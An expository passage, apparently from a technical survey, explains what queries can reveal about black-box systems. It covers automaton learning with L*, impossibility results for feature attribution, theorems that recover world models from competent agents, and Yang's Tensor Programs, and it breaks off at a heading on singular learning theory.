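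However, if two machines have at most *n* states each and differ at all, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs makes them give different outputs. The proof puts the states of both machines together and groups them by their outputs for every single input, then for every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once a round splits no group, no later round will. There are at most 2*n* states, so the splitting ends after at most 2*n* − 1 rounds.

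### Learning a machine by asking questions

Trying every sequence of that length is rarely practical. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, needs far fewer queries. It learns a finite automaton by asking two kinds of question: what the machine outputs after a given sequence of inputs, and whether the learner's current hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is wrong, the answer includes a sequence on which it fails.

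Two sequences lead to the same state exactly if every continuation gives the same output after both. L* keeps a table with sequences as rows and continuations as columns, and treats rows as the same state for as long as they agree. Take a box with one button and a lamp that is lit whenever the number of presses is a multiple of three:

1. The lamp is lit at the start, dark after one press and dark after two. The learner has not tried any continuations yet, so the last two cases look like the same state.
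2. It proposes a machine with two states, in which the first press turns the lamp off for good.
3. The answer to the second kind of question is that this is wrong, because the lamp is lit after three presses.
4. One press and two presses must therefore be different states, since one more press leaves the lamp dark after the first and lights it after the second. The learner adds "one more press" as a column.
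5. The rows for zero, one and two presses now all differ. The row for three presses matches the one for zero, so the third press leads back to the start, and the new hypothesis is correct.

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* − 1 corrections. The number of questions of the first kind grows only polynomially with *n* and the length of the counterexamples.

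The first kind of question requires a restart before each sequence, which is the second of the three assumptions. Opening a new conversation may be enough to restart a chatbot, but if an agent keeps files, the tester has to restore those too. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a version that works without restarts, for machines in which every state stays reachable.

The second kind of question is harder to replace, because a black box cannot answer it and Moore's theorem rules out a finite test that always would. Conformance testing makes a finite test possible by assuming a limit on the machine's size. Suppose the hypothesis has *n* states, the real machine has at most *m*, and there are *k* possible inputs. In a method from the 1970s, the tester goes to each state of the hypothesis, tries every sequence of up to *m* − *n* + 1 inputs from there, and checks which state the machine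 has reached. If the machine passes every test, it provably behaves the same as the hypothesis.

The number of tests grows as *k*^(*m* − *n* + 1), and no testing method can avoid this growth in the worst case. A lock with a six-digit code needs only six states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to five. Until the right code is entered, it behaves exactly like a one-state machine that rejects everything, so a tester may have to try a million codes to tell the two apart. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional state that the tester wants to rule out multiplies the number of tests by 50,000.

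### Automata from trained networks

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used L* on trained recurrent networks. L* needs to know whether a given string is accepted, and they found this by running the network. It also needs to know whether its proposed automaton is correct. To test this, they divided the network's internal states into a few large regions, compared the resulting machine with the proposed automaton, and refined the regions when the machine's output differed from the network's. The method reads activations, so it is not black-box, and agreement does not prove that the automaton matches the network. But each counterexample is genuine, because they checked it against the network. In one case they found strings that a network wrongly accepted as email addresses, although it had made no mistakes on its test data.

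A language model gives probabilities instead of yes or no, so the three researchers adapted L* in 2019 to extract weighted automata, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next token. The table's cells now contain probabilities, and a network rarely gives exactly the same ones in two different contexts, so the algorithm treats rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a set tolerance. This means L* is no longer exact. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.55, and 0.55 matches 0.60, but 0.50 does not match 0.60. Which contexts count as one state therefore depends partly on how the algorithm groups them.

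The method also depends on the third assumption. If the learner sees only sampled tokens, it needs about 2,400 of them to estimate one probability near one half to within 0.02, and the table has many cells. If it can read the probabilities, the tolerance must still exceed the noise that Fu and colleagues measured. A deployed language model has finitely many states, but far too many for conformance testing to identify it exactly.

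### Why feature attributions can mislead

Most researchers who probe a model want to know much less than its complete behaviour. They may ask whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Feature attribution methods are a popular way to answer such questions. They assign each input feature a number that is supposed to measure its contribution to the output.

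Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large group of feature attribution methods can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference inputs, called the baseline (for pictures, often a single black image). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's number depends only on its own function. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of a feature over many combinations of the others, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

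The baseline also has to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models has to be rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks easily meet the second condition.

The valve program, with temperature as its only feature, illustrates the proof. It opens the valve to 20 per cent at 20 degrees and to 92 per cent at a baseline of 14 degrees, so by completeness the attribution must be 20 − 92 = −72. A user might conclude that the valve would close further if the room were slightly warmer, which is true of this program. Another program could give the same outputs at 14 and 20 degrees but open the valve further as the temperature rises from 19 to 21. Its attribution would also be −72, but the user's conclusion would be false.

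The general proof follows the same pattern:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input, and let the model depend on only one feature.
2. By linearity and completeness, the attribution for that feature is the output at the input minus the average output on the baseline.
3. Change the model far from the input until the average on the baseline gives whatever attribution one wants.

Every attribution is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. The theorem states that, for any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

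This result concerns the worst model in a class, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that trained models are better behaved. First, in a family of very simple curves, *ax*^*n* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves, given a suitable baseline. Second, they trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and compared the attributions with how each model actually responded when one feature was changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

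The theorem does not apply to the model's slope at the input, because the slope is not complete, and for small enough changes the slope provably gives the right answer. The theorem also does not apply to covering one patch at a time, as in the dog example, because the effects of separate patches need not add up to any particular total. Covering a patch shows only what happens if that patch turns grey. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead of single ones.

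Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question exactly and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, the tester tries random values from it. This gives no false alarms, and if the model's steepness has a known limit, the tester can calculate the chance of missing an effect. For example, if the output changes no faster than the input, and changing the feature by up to 5 per cent can change the output by 1 per cent, each query has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the effect. Five queries then find it with a probability of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a 90 per cent chance of finding an effect takes about 20,000 queries. The calculation also assumes exact outputs, because if they are noisy, a change in the output doesn't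 by itself prove that the feature matters.

### What a finite number of queries can establish

A tester can put a statistical bound on a system's failure rate without knowing the system's size or design. Suppose the tester fixes a distribution of inputs, draws *n* inputs from it independently, and sees no failures. A system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most e^(−*pn*). This is below 5 per cent once *pn* exceeds 3, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. After 3,000 successful tests, that bound is one in a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million successful tests.

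This works for stochastic systems with a hidden seed, because the system's own random draws count towards its failure rate. It does require that no memory carries over from one query to the next. The valve program with the counter violates this, passing every test up to query *N* and then failing nearly every one after that. Later inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test inputs, which is a strong assumption if people are looking for inputs that make the system fail.

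Random tests can also replace the second kind of question in L*. Angluin proved that, with high probability, the algorithm then finds an automaton that disagrees with the black box on at most a chosen fraction of sequences drawn from the test distribution. The automaton may still be wrong about a rare sequence, such as the lock's code.

Identifying a system exactly requires a limit on its size, which queries cannot provide. Engineers can derive a limit on the number of states from the size of the memory, or a limit on a network's steepness from its weights, but both require some information about the system's internals. For some agents, evidence of competence can replace such a limit, and queries about their choices can then recover a world model, an approximation of the probabilities with which actions change the environment.

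## Theorems that infer a world model from competent behaviour

In 2021, Wentworth proposed a research programme to prove what he called selection theorems. Natural selection, the training of neural networks and competition between firms all favour systems that perform well. A selection theorem states that any system that achieves a given performance must have a certain structure, whether or not such a process produced it. Because the theorem assumes only that the system achieves this performance, it is not limited to a particular architecture.

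### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an early candidate for such a theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). Their regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the two together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose an unheated greenhouse is 10 degrees in cold weather and 20 degrees in warm weather, and its heater adds 10 degrees. A good regulator turns the heater on when the weather is cold and off when it is warm, so the temperature is always 20 degrees.

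Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator always takes the same action in the same state. If it chose randomly between two actions with different outcomes, the entropy of the outcomes would be higher than if it always took the better action. They called the regulator's rule, which assigns an action to every state, a model of the system.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this proves only that the regulator acts deterministically. Its rule could assign the same action to every state. For example, if a deep, unheated cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather, the best regulator leaves the heater off all year. This rule counts as a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather.

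Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021. In his version, the regulator receives some data about the system and has to store something in memory before it is given its task. Suppose that one barometer reading in the evening means a 30 per cent chance of rain the next day, and another means 60 per cent. In the morning, the regulator has to choose between a prize if it rains and a lottery that pays the same prize with 45 per cent probability. The lottery is better after the first reading and the bet on rain is better after the second, so a regulator that stored both readings in the same way would make the wrong choice in one of the two cases.

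If the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator's memory has to distinguish any two sets of data that imply different probabilities for the system's states. If it stores nothing else, its memory is equivalent to a list of those probabilities. The variety of tasks makes this model necessary, because if the task were fixed in advance, the regulator could just store the answer. But the repaired theorem still applies only to optimal regulators, and trained systems are not optimal.

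### Either-or questions

Richens and colleagues assume only a certain level of competence and prove how accurate the agent's world model must be at that level. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees the current state and can reach every state from every other.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth is how many it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

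The agent is a policy, a rule that maps the history so far and a goal to the next action. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible chance of reaching a goal is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it with a probability of at least 0.45. The agent must meet this limit for every goal up to a depth *n*. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training and do not require its preferences to be rational.

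To find one transition probability, a tester gives the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives and watches which one it chooses. Suppose a robot can push a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability *P* = 0.3. The door closes again after every attempt. The robot's goal is as follows:

- Either it turns left first, and the door then opens at most *k* times in *N* pushes.
- Or it turns right first, and the door then opens more than *k* times in *N* pushes.

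The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its success depends on choosing the more likely alternative. Its first move shows which one it has chosen. With ten pushes, the chance of at most two openings is 0.383, so a perfect robot turns right when *k* = 2. The chance of at most three openings is 0.650, so it turns left when *k* = 3. The tester raises *k* from 0 until the robot switches, here at 3, and estimates *P* as 3/10. A perfect robot would switch at the same point for any *P* between about 0.26 and 0.35, so ten pushes give only a rough estimate.

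An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.4, it may choose the worse alternative if this has at least 60 per cent of the better one's chance. At *k* = 2 the chances are 0.383 and 0.617, so it may already turn left there. The general bound follows in three steps:

1. Let *X* be the number of successes in *N* attempts and *j* the value of *k* at which the agent switches. At *j* it preferred "at most *j*", and just before that it preferred "more than *j* − 1". Given its failure rate, both *X* ≤ *j* and *X* ≥ *j* must therefore have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this is 1/2, so *j* is the median.
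2. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, *X* is *t* or more standard deviations above its mean with a probability of at most 1/(1 + *t*²). The same holds below the mean. So *j* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean.
3. The mean of *X* is *NP* and its standard deviation is √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). After division by *N*, the estimate *j*/*N* differs from *P* by at most

√(*P*(1 − *P*) / (*N*(1 − δ))).

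Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first move adds another. *N* attempts therefore need a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1, and Richens and colleagues write the bound as

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If δ is small and *n* is large, the error is only of the order of δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

This theorem applies to agents of any design, and its conclusion is nontrivial. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, must encode an accurate model if it does so for long enough goals. According to the bound, it needs ten times as many attempts as a perfect agent for the same accuracy.

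The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a push breaks the door once in a thousand attempts, a perfect agent asked about 50 pushes bets that the door will not break, and the estimated probability is 0. The absolute error is only 0.001, but the model leaves out the event that might matter most for safety.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals extend only one step ahead, its behaviour gives no information about any single transition probability, even if it pursues those goals perfectly. The agent only has to identify the best action, and its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects. In such an environment, *P* could be anything from 0 to 1.

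### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing.

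The method worked well anyway. The mean error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. With questions of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the least data and 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the second figure only to 0.031, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes.

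However, these agents were model-based: each estimated the transition probabilities from its data and used the estimates to plan. The experiment shows that a tester can recover such a model without looking inside the agent, and that the method works despite serious violations of the assumption. It does not test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without any explicit model would also have to acquire one.

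### Transition probabilities and causes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem with a stronger condition and conclusion. It shows that an agent that performs well under a large set of distributional shifts, meaning changes to the environment itself, must have learned an approximate causal model.

Suppose the state of a room consists of its temperature and the reading of a thermometer. The transition probabilities describe how the two change together after each action, which is enough to plan for any goal in that room. But an agent generally can't tell from them whether the temperature determines the reading or the other way round. It needs to know this to adapt when somebody holds a match to the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in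 an old one.

### What determinism was worth

Richens and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the agent is deterministic. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version of their result for stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to actions. This version requires a failure rate below 1/2 and gives a looser bound.

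At a failure rate of 1/2, an agent can defeat the questions by tossing a coin. Suppose the robot knows nothing about the door, turns left or right with equal probability, and then keeps pushing. The chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so the robot succeeds with probability

½ × P(*X* ≤ *k*) + ½ × P(*X* > *k*) = ½.

No agent can succeed with probability above 1, so the robot always has at least half the best possible chance. Its random first move has the same probabilities for every *k* and door, so it reveals nothing about *P*.

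More elaborate questions could not remove this limit, although Cifuentes attributes it to the use of questions with only two alternatives. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, and an agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which environment's best policy to follow. In either environment it has the right policy half the time, so its failure rate is at most 1/2 for every goal of every depth. It follows the same rule in both, so its choices cannot show which one it is in. So at failure rates of 1/2 or more, stochastic agents need not encode an accurate model, although deterministic agents must.

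When δ is below 1/2, a stochastic agent has to favour the better alternative if it is clearly better. An agent that chose it no more than half the time would succeed with probability at most 1/2, which is too low once the better alternative's chance of success exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)), or 0.556 for δ = 0.1. A deterministic agent has slightly less freedom. It can choose the worse alternative only if the better one's chance is at most 1/(2 − δ), or 0.526 for the same δ.

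Cifuentes derives the bound

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)*L* / *N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Both papers count depth the same way, but *n* is the number of attempts in Cifuentes's formula and the depth in the earlier one. At depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, with *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.068 for deterministic agents and 0.113 for stochastic ones.

Most of this gap has nothing to do with randomness. At δ = 0, an agent can toss a coin only if both alternatives are equally good, yet the two bounds are already 0.065 and 0.106. The difference arises because Cifuentes uses another inequality in place of Chebyshev's. If we put Cifuentes's condition for stochastic agents into Chebyshev's inequality, the bound becomes

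√(*P*(1 − *P*) / (*N*(1 − 2δ))).

This is the formula for deterministic agents with 2δ in place of δ. The table compares the three bounds for 50 attempts and *P* = 0.3.

| Failure rate δ | Deterministic, Richens and colleagues | Stochastic, Cifuentes | Stochastic, with Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
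| 0.49 | 0.091 | 0.254 | 0.458 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | none | none |

For a competent agent, then, assuming determinism added very little to the result. But an agent that randomises is harder to test in practice, because the tester has to know which alternative it favours. If the tester can see only the agent's moves and not their probabilities, they have to repeat each question many times, as with the classifier whose seed was hidden.

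### Simpler goals

The questions about the door are short in English but very long in the formal language of goals. For 50 pushes, the two alternatives together list every possible order of successes and failures, of which there are 2^50, or about 10^15. Cifuentes also proves a version for deterministic agents in which each goal offers only two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures.

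If *P* = 0.3, a single opening has probability 0.3, three failures in a row 0.343, and four in a row 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From these two choices a tester can calculate that *P* lies between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues had already used goals of this type in their experiment, and described them as simpler but with weaker guarantees. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks as log *n*/*n*. For a fixed failure rate between 0 and 1/2, this is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

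The drawback is that long runs are very unlikely. The probability of 50 failures in a row is about one in 55 million, and the agent has to compare this with an equally unlikely run of openings. The theorem still applies, because the failure rate is relative to the best possible chance of success. But no tester could tell from the results whether an agent was competent at such goals. In the original questions, by contrast, the better alternative always has a chance of at least 1/2.

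### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes extends the theorem for stochastic policies to environments that the agent sees only partly, with the same bound. A sufficiently competent agent must therefore encode all the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it.

This happens because the goals set no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random. It will eventually reach the door and push it by chance, and whether the door opens then counts toward the goal. The agent can succeed this way without ever learning that it has. Random wandering is an optimal way to pursue these goals, so the only decision that matters is the first one, between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*".

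Randomness is also useful here. Suppose two rooms look alike, and the way out requires one action in the first and a different action in the second. An agent that always takes the same action in rooms that look alike will never get out, but one that chooses between the two actions by tossing a coin eventually will.

The theorem shows only that an agent that makes these choices well must have got information about the probabilities from somewhere, for example from being told during training which goals it had reached. It does not explain how a blind agent could learn them. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays carried a penalty. The result does fail if the goals depend only on what the agent observes, because an agent that always observes the same thing can then perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden states.

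Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. (A POMDP is an environment that the agent sees only partly.) They assume that a tester can reset the environment, bring the agent back to the same history and question it again. The tester can also accept any history that leaves the agent with nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state, which adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

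### Competence on average

A limit on the worst-case failure rate is a demanding condition, and the agents in the experiment did not meet it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of questions, and also allows stochastic policies. If the better option has a 0.8 chance of success and the worse one 0.2, an agent that always picks the worse option falls 75 per cent short of the best possible chance. An agent that falls 7.5 per cent short therefore picks the worse option only a tenth of the time. A limit on the average failure rate thus also limits how often the agent makes clear mistakes.

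Nayebi's bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. If the average failure rate is 0.1, the bound on the mean error in the transition probabilities stays above 0.1. This makes sense because an agent can have that average by being perfect on nine-tenths of the transitions and always failing on the rest. For 50 attempts the bound is well above 0.3, which is too loose to be very useful. The errors in the experiment with 20 states were far smaller, so the bound seems to overestimate the error for agents whose ignorance is spread more evenly.

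When the agent sees only part of its environment, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. A test specifies a series of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the actions will lead to an observation from the set. This avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's result, because the agent bets on something it could observe. A single bet gives little information about the probability, because agents that face a 60 per cent and a 90 per cent chance both bet on the event. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets need not determine the probabilities.

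The remedy is to offer the agent the kind of choice used in the barometer example. The agent can either bet on the event or take a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the tester repeats the offer with different chances. The point at which the agent starts to prefer the lottery shows how likely it takes the event to be. With *K* lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an average failure rate of δ, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4*K*²). For ten lotteries and δ = 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

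Nayebi also proves a version of Wentworth's repair that works for imperfect agents. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and the agent's memory does not distinguish the two histories. The agent then bets the same way after both, even though the better bet after one is the worse bet after the other, so its average failure rate on these bets is at least 0.375. Any agent that does better must remember which history it has seen.

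Several corollaries apply this to more specific sets of tasks. For example, if the best bet depends on which of several conditions currently holds, a competent agent must keep track of the condition. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to the functional building blocks of emotion, but the theorem establishes only that the agent's memory must distinguish the conditions. Another corollary is that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and remember nothing beyond what the clear bets require, their memories must be translatable into each other. That they remember nothing else is a strong assumption, since nobody has shown that trained networks forget everything they don't need.

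### Which assumptions were boilerplate

These results bear on Wentworth's claim in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate* that many assumptions are boilerplate, included only because a proof needs some definite setting. One of his examples is a theorem that any continuous function that always increases with its inputs and does not depend on their order can be turned into addition, as logarithms do for multiplication. Without the condition that the function always increases, it can still be written as an addition of vectors. People who reject a theorem because one of its assumptions is unrealistic may therefore miss its main idea. He applied this argument mainly to theorems that derive rational preferences and beliefs from the threat of losing money for nothing.

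A critic replied that well-informed opponents usually know about the weaker version and do not believe it. The critic said that it often rests on hand-waving rather than a proof like the strong version's, and that whether it keeps the central idea "is exactly what is at issue". The critic's example was completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this assumption in 1962. Another participant read Aumann's paper and concluded that the theory gives up only the uniqueness of the utility function, which does not seem a big loss and so supports Wentworth.

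Somebody else said that a theorem also needs a good empirical record. Aumann's agreement theorem implies that honest, rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot continue to disagree. The theorem is robust to small changes in its assumptions, but people disagree all the time. Others replied that, among people who trust each other, it applies whenever somebody learns a fact by being told.

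People have now proved several theorems about world models, so we can compare an original theorem with its weaker versions. The case of determinism mostly supports Wentworth. The same questions work without assuming determinism, and accuracy hardly changes at failure rates around 0.1. But the critic was right that somebody had to work this out. The original bound, for deterministic agents, passes smoothly through a failure rate of 1/2, so it gives no sign that the result stops applying to stochastic agents at that rate.

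Full observability seems less like a routine assumption. Cifuentes's theorem does without it and is true, but it concerns goals that an agent can reach without noticing. Getting a useful result about observations required asking different questions. Replacing the worst case with an average keeps the main idea but leaves an error that deeper goals cannot remove.

The assumption that the agent can always return to an earlier state is more important for safety. The questions about the door require *N* attempts, and a robot that falls down the stairs and breaks gets only one. With one attempt, the either-or question reveals only whether the probability is above or below 1/2. Nayebi's lotteries avoid this problem because a lottery's known probability provides the comparison that would otherwise need repeated attempts. But they require the agent to choose competently between lotteries and events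 in the world, including events that nobody wants to try out.

All these theorems also assume a finite environment whose states or observations the tester can list. No such list exists for an agent that browses the internet and writes code, so the theorems do not yet apply to it.

### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be general without a world model. They also suggest using the method for safety when a capable agent works in an environment that people do not understand. People could extract the agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans.

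This proposal's condition on competence is hard to check. To measure an agent's failure rate, a tester has to know the best possible chance of reaching each goal, which depends on the transition probabilities that the method is supposed to reveal. The tester could instead let the agent carry out the goals and count its successes, but anyone who watches the robot push the door 50 times can also count how often it opens. The method is therefore useful only if the tester has good reason to think that an agent that proved competent on some goals is also competent on others, which the theorem assumes and cannot establish.

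The recovered model describes the true environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same proof recovers the agent's own model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, but this version assumes from the start that the agent has one. They contrast their theorem with older ones, such as Leonard Savage's, that represent an agent with consistent preferences as if it had beliefs and a utility function. It may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world.

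Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. For example, the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For 50 attempts, *k* can take 51 values, from 0 to 50, so the tester has 102,000 questions from a given starting state. An agent could store the correct first move for each question in a table of 102,000 bits, about 13 kilobytes, and choose every later move at random. It would be optimal for all these goals without predicting or planning anything, and the tester could still work out the transition probabilities from its answers to within about 0.02.

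The table does contain the information, and whoever filled it in must have had it. So the theorem is correct about this agent, but "world model" means much less here than in ordinary speech. The theorem also gives researchers little help in finding the model inside a network. The policy is a function of the network's activations, so the information must be in the network, but it could be scattered over a hundred thousand separate entries. Interpretability researchers often look for a model with a probe, a small program trained to read a feature, such as the position of a chess piece, from the activations. A probe can show where the information is, but it may compute part of the feature itself.

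Must a system that behaves like an agent also be built like one, with separate parts that, for example, model the world and search for plans? Alex Altair, Cifuentes's colleague at Dovetail Research, calls this the agent structure problem. If there is no limit on size, the answer is no, because a lookup table can produce the same behaviour without those parts. Altair therefore suggests considering only systems that are much smaller than the table they would need. The proof by Richens and colleagues relies on a small set of questions, and a small table could hold the answers. But the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, and no physical system could store an answer for each. An agent that is competent at all of them has to compute its answers, but nobody has yet proved that this must involve a separate model and a search.

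## Theorems that cover families of neural network architectures

The theorems about world models set no conditions on an agent's design, and they reveal little about its internals. Two other bodies of theory set more conditions but still cover many architectures. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs restrict the operations a network may use, and Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory restricts how a model's predictions may depend on its parameters.

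### A small language for networks

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with a single, very wide hidden layer and random weights, as it has before training, behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Other researchers later proved the same for several deeper designs, one at a time. In *Tensor Programs I*, Yang (2019) remarked that theory would never catch up with practice if every new architecture needed its own paper, so he defined a small language called NETSOR and proved the result for every network written in it.

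A NETSOR program is a fixed list of steps. The steps work on vectors of *n* numbers, where *n* is the network's width, and each does one of three things:

- It multiplies a vector by a matrix of random weights, which are normally distributed with a variance proportional to 1/*n*.
- It adds vectors, each multiplied by a constant.
- It applies a function, such as ReLU, to each position of one or more vectors.

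*Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2021) points out that one such program describes infinitely many networks with the same architecture but different widths.

Yang's main result, the Master Theorem, is about the vectors produced by the first two kinds of step. In a wide network, the numbers that these vectors have at any one position behave like one draw from a joint normal distribution, which is the same for every position. More exactly, for any function of these numbers that does not grow too fast, the average over all *n* positions converges with probability 1 to the function's expected value under that distribution as *n* grows. Yang also gives a rule for calculating the distribution line by line.

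It takes two more steps to show that the network is a Gaussian process:

1. The network's output is the sum of the last vector's entries, each multiplied by its own random weight, divided by √*n*. For any given last vector, this sum is exactly normal, and its variance is proportional to the average of the squared entries.
2. By the Master Theorem, that average converges to a fixed number, so in the limit the output is normal with a fixed variance. For two inputs, the average product of the entries gives the covariance of the outputs in the same way.

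For example, suppose a ReLU layer receives two orthogonal inputs, so that at each position the numbers for the two inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which raises the mean of each to 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Because the two numbers are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their means, 1/(2π), or about 0.16. The expected square of each is 1/2. The correlation after the next matrix is therefore 0.16/0.5, or about 0.32, up from 0. Another ReLU layer raises it to about 0.49. In the limit, the architecture affects the random network only through calculations like this one.

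The older proofs went through the network layer by layer and needed fresh random weights in each layer, so they failed for recurrent networks, which use the same matrix at every step. Yang's proof allows a program to reuse a matrix any number of times. To express attention and some kinds of normalisation, the language must be extended so that a function can also depend on averages over a whole vector. The extended language covers all the standard designs of 2019, and the theorem will apply to any future design that uses only the same operations and meets the same mild conditions. Checking whether a design qualifies only requires writing out the network's steps.

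### What the language leaves out

The language does not include steps that sort a vector's entries or pick out the largest, because such steps neither treat each position separately nor depend only on averages. The basic version also excludes networks that use both a matrix and its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), although later versions allow this. A program is a fixed list of steps, so it always ends and the halting problem does not arise. But an agent whose next step depends on its earlier output would need a different list for each course of events.

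For attention, the limit depends on how the scores are scaled. A transformer computes an attention score by multiplying two vectors of length *d* entry by entry and adding the products. Yang's version divides the sum by *d*, while transformers in practice divide it by √*d*. If independent random matrices produced the two vectors, dividing by *d* makes every score converge to zero as *d* grows, so each token weights all the others equally. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores random, and with a fixed number of attention heads the output is then generally not Gaussian. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, cite recent work that extends the Master Theorem to attention with the usual scaling.

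Real networks also have a finite width. Yang tested four architectures, including a transformer, at widths from 32 to 8,192, with 100 random networks for each width. The difference from the infinite-width prediction fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width, so halving the difference took a network four times as wide. Agazzi and colleagues have now proved a bound of this order for all programs in the basic language, as long as the functions have limited steepness, and for a restricted extension that covers attention-type layers. Their bound contains a constant that depends on the program but not on its width. They prove that the constant exists but don't give its value, so the bound can't be used to calculate how far a particular network is from the limit.

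The results so far concern untrained networks. Training also fits into the framework because gradient descent is a series of matrix multiplications, additions and simple functions, though it needs transposes. Agazzi and colleagues summarise the later results as covering essentially any standard architecture. In one kind of limit, each weight moves so little that the network's internal features stay as they were initially. A fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, then describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, and one can calculate the whole course of training from it. If the weights and learning rates are scaled differently, the features do change. Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that limits exist in this case too, but no fixed kernel describes them. For training, Agazzi and colleagues mention a finite-width error bound only for shallow networks.

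### Singular learning theory

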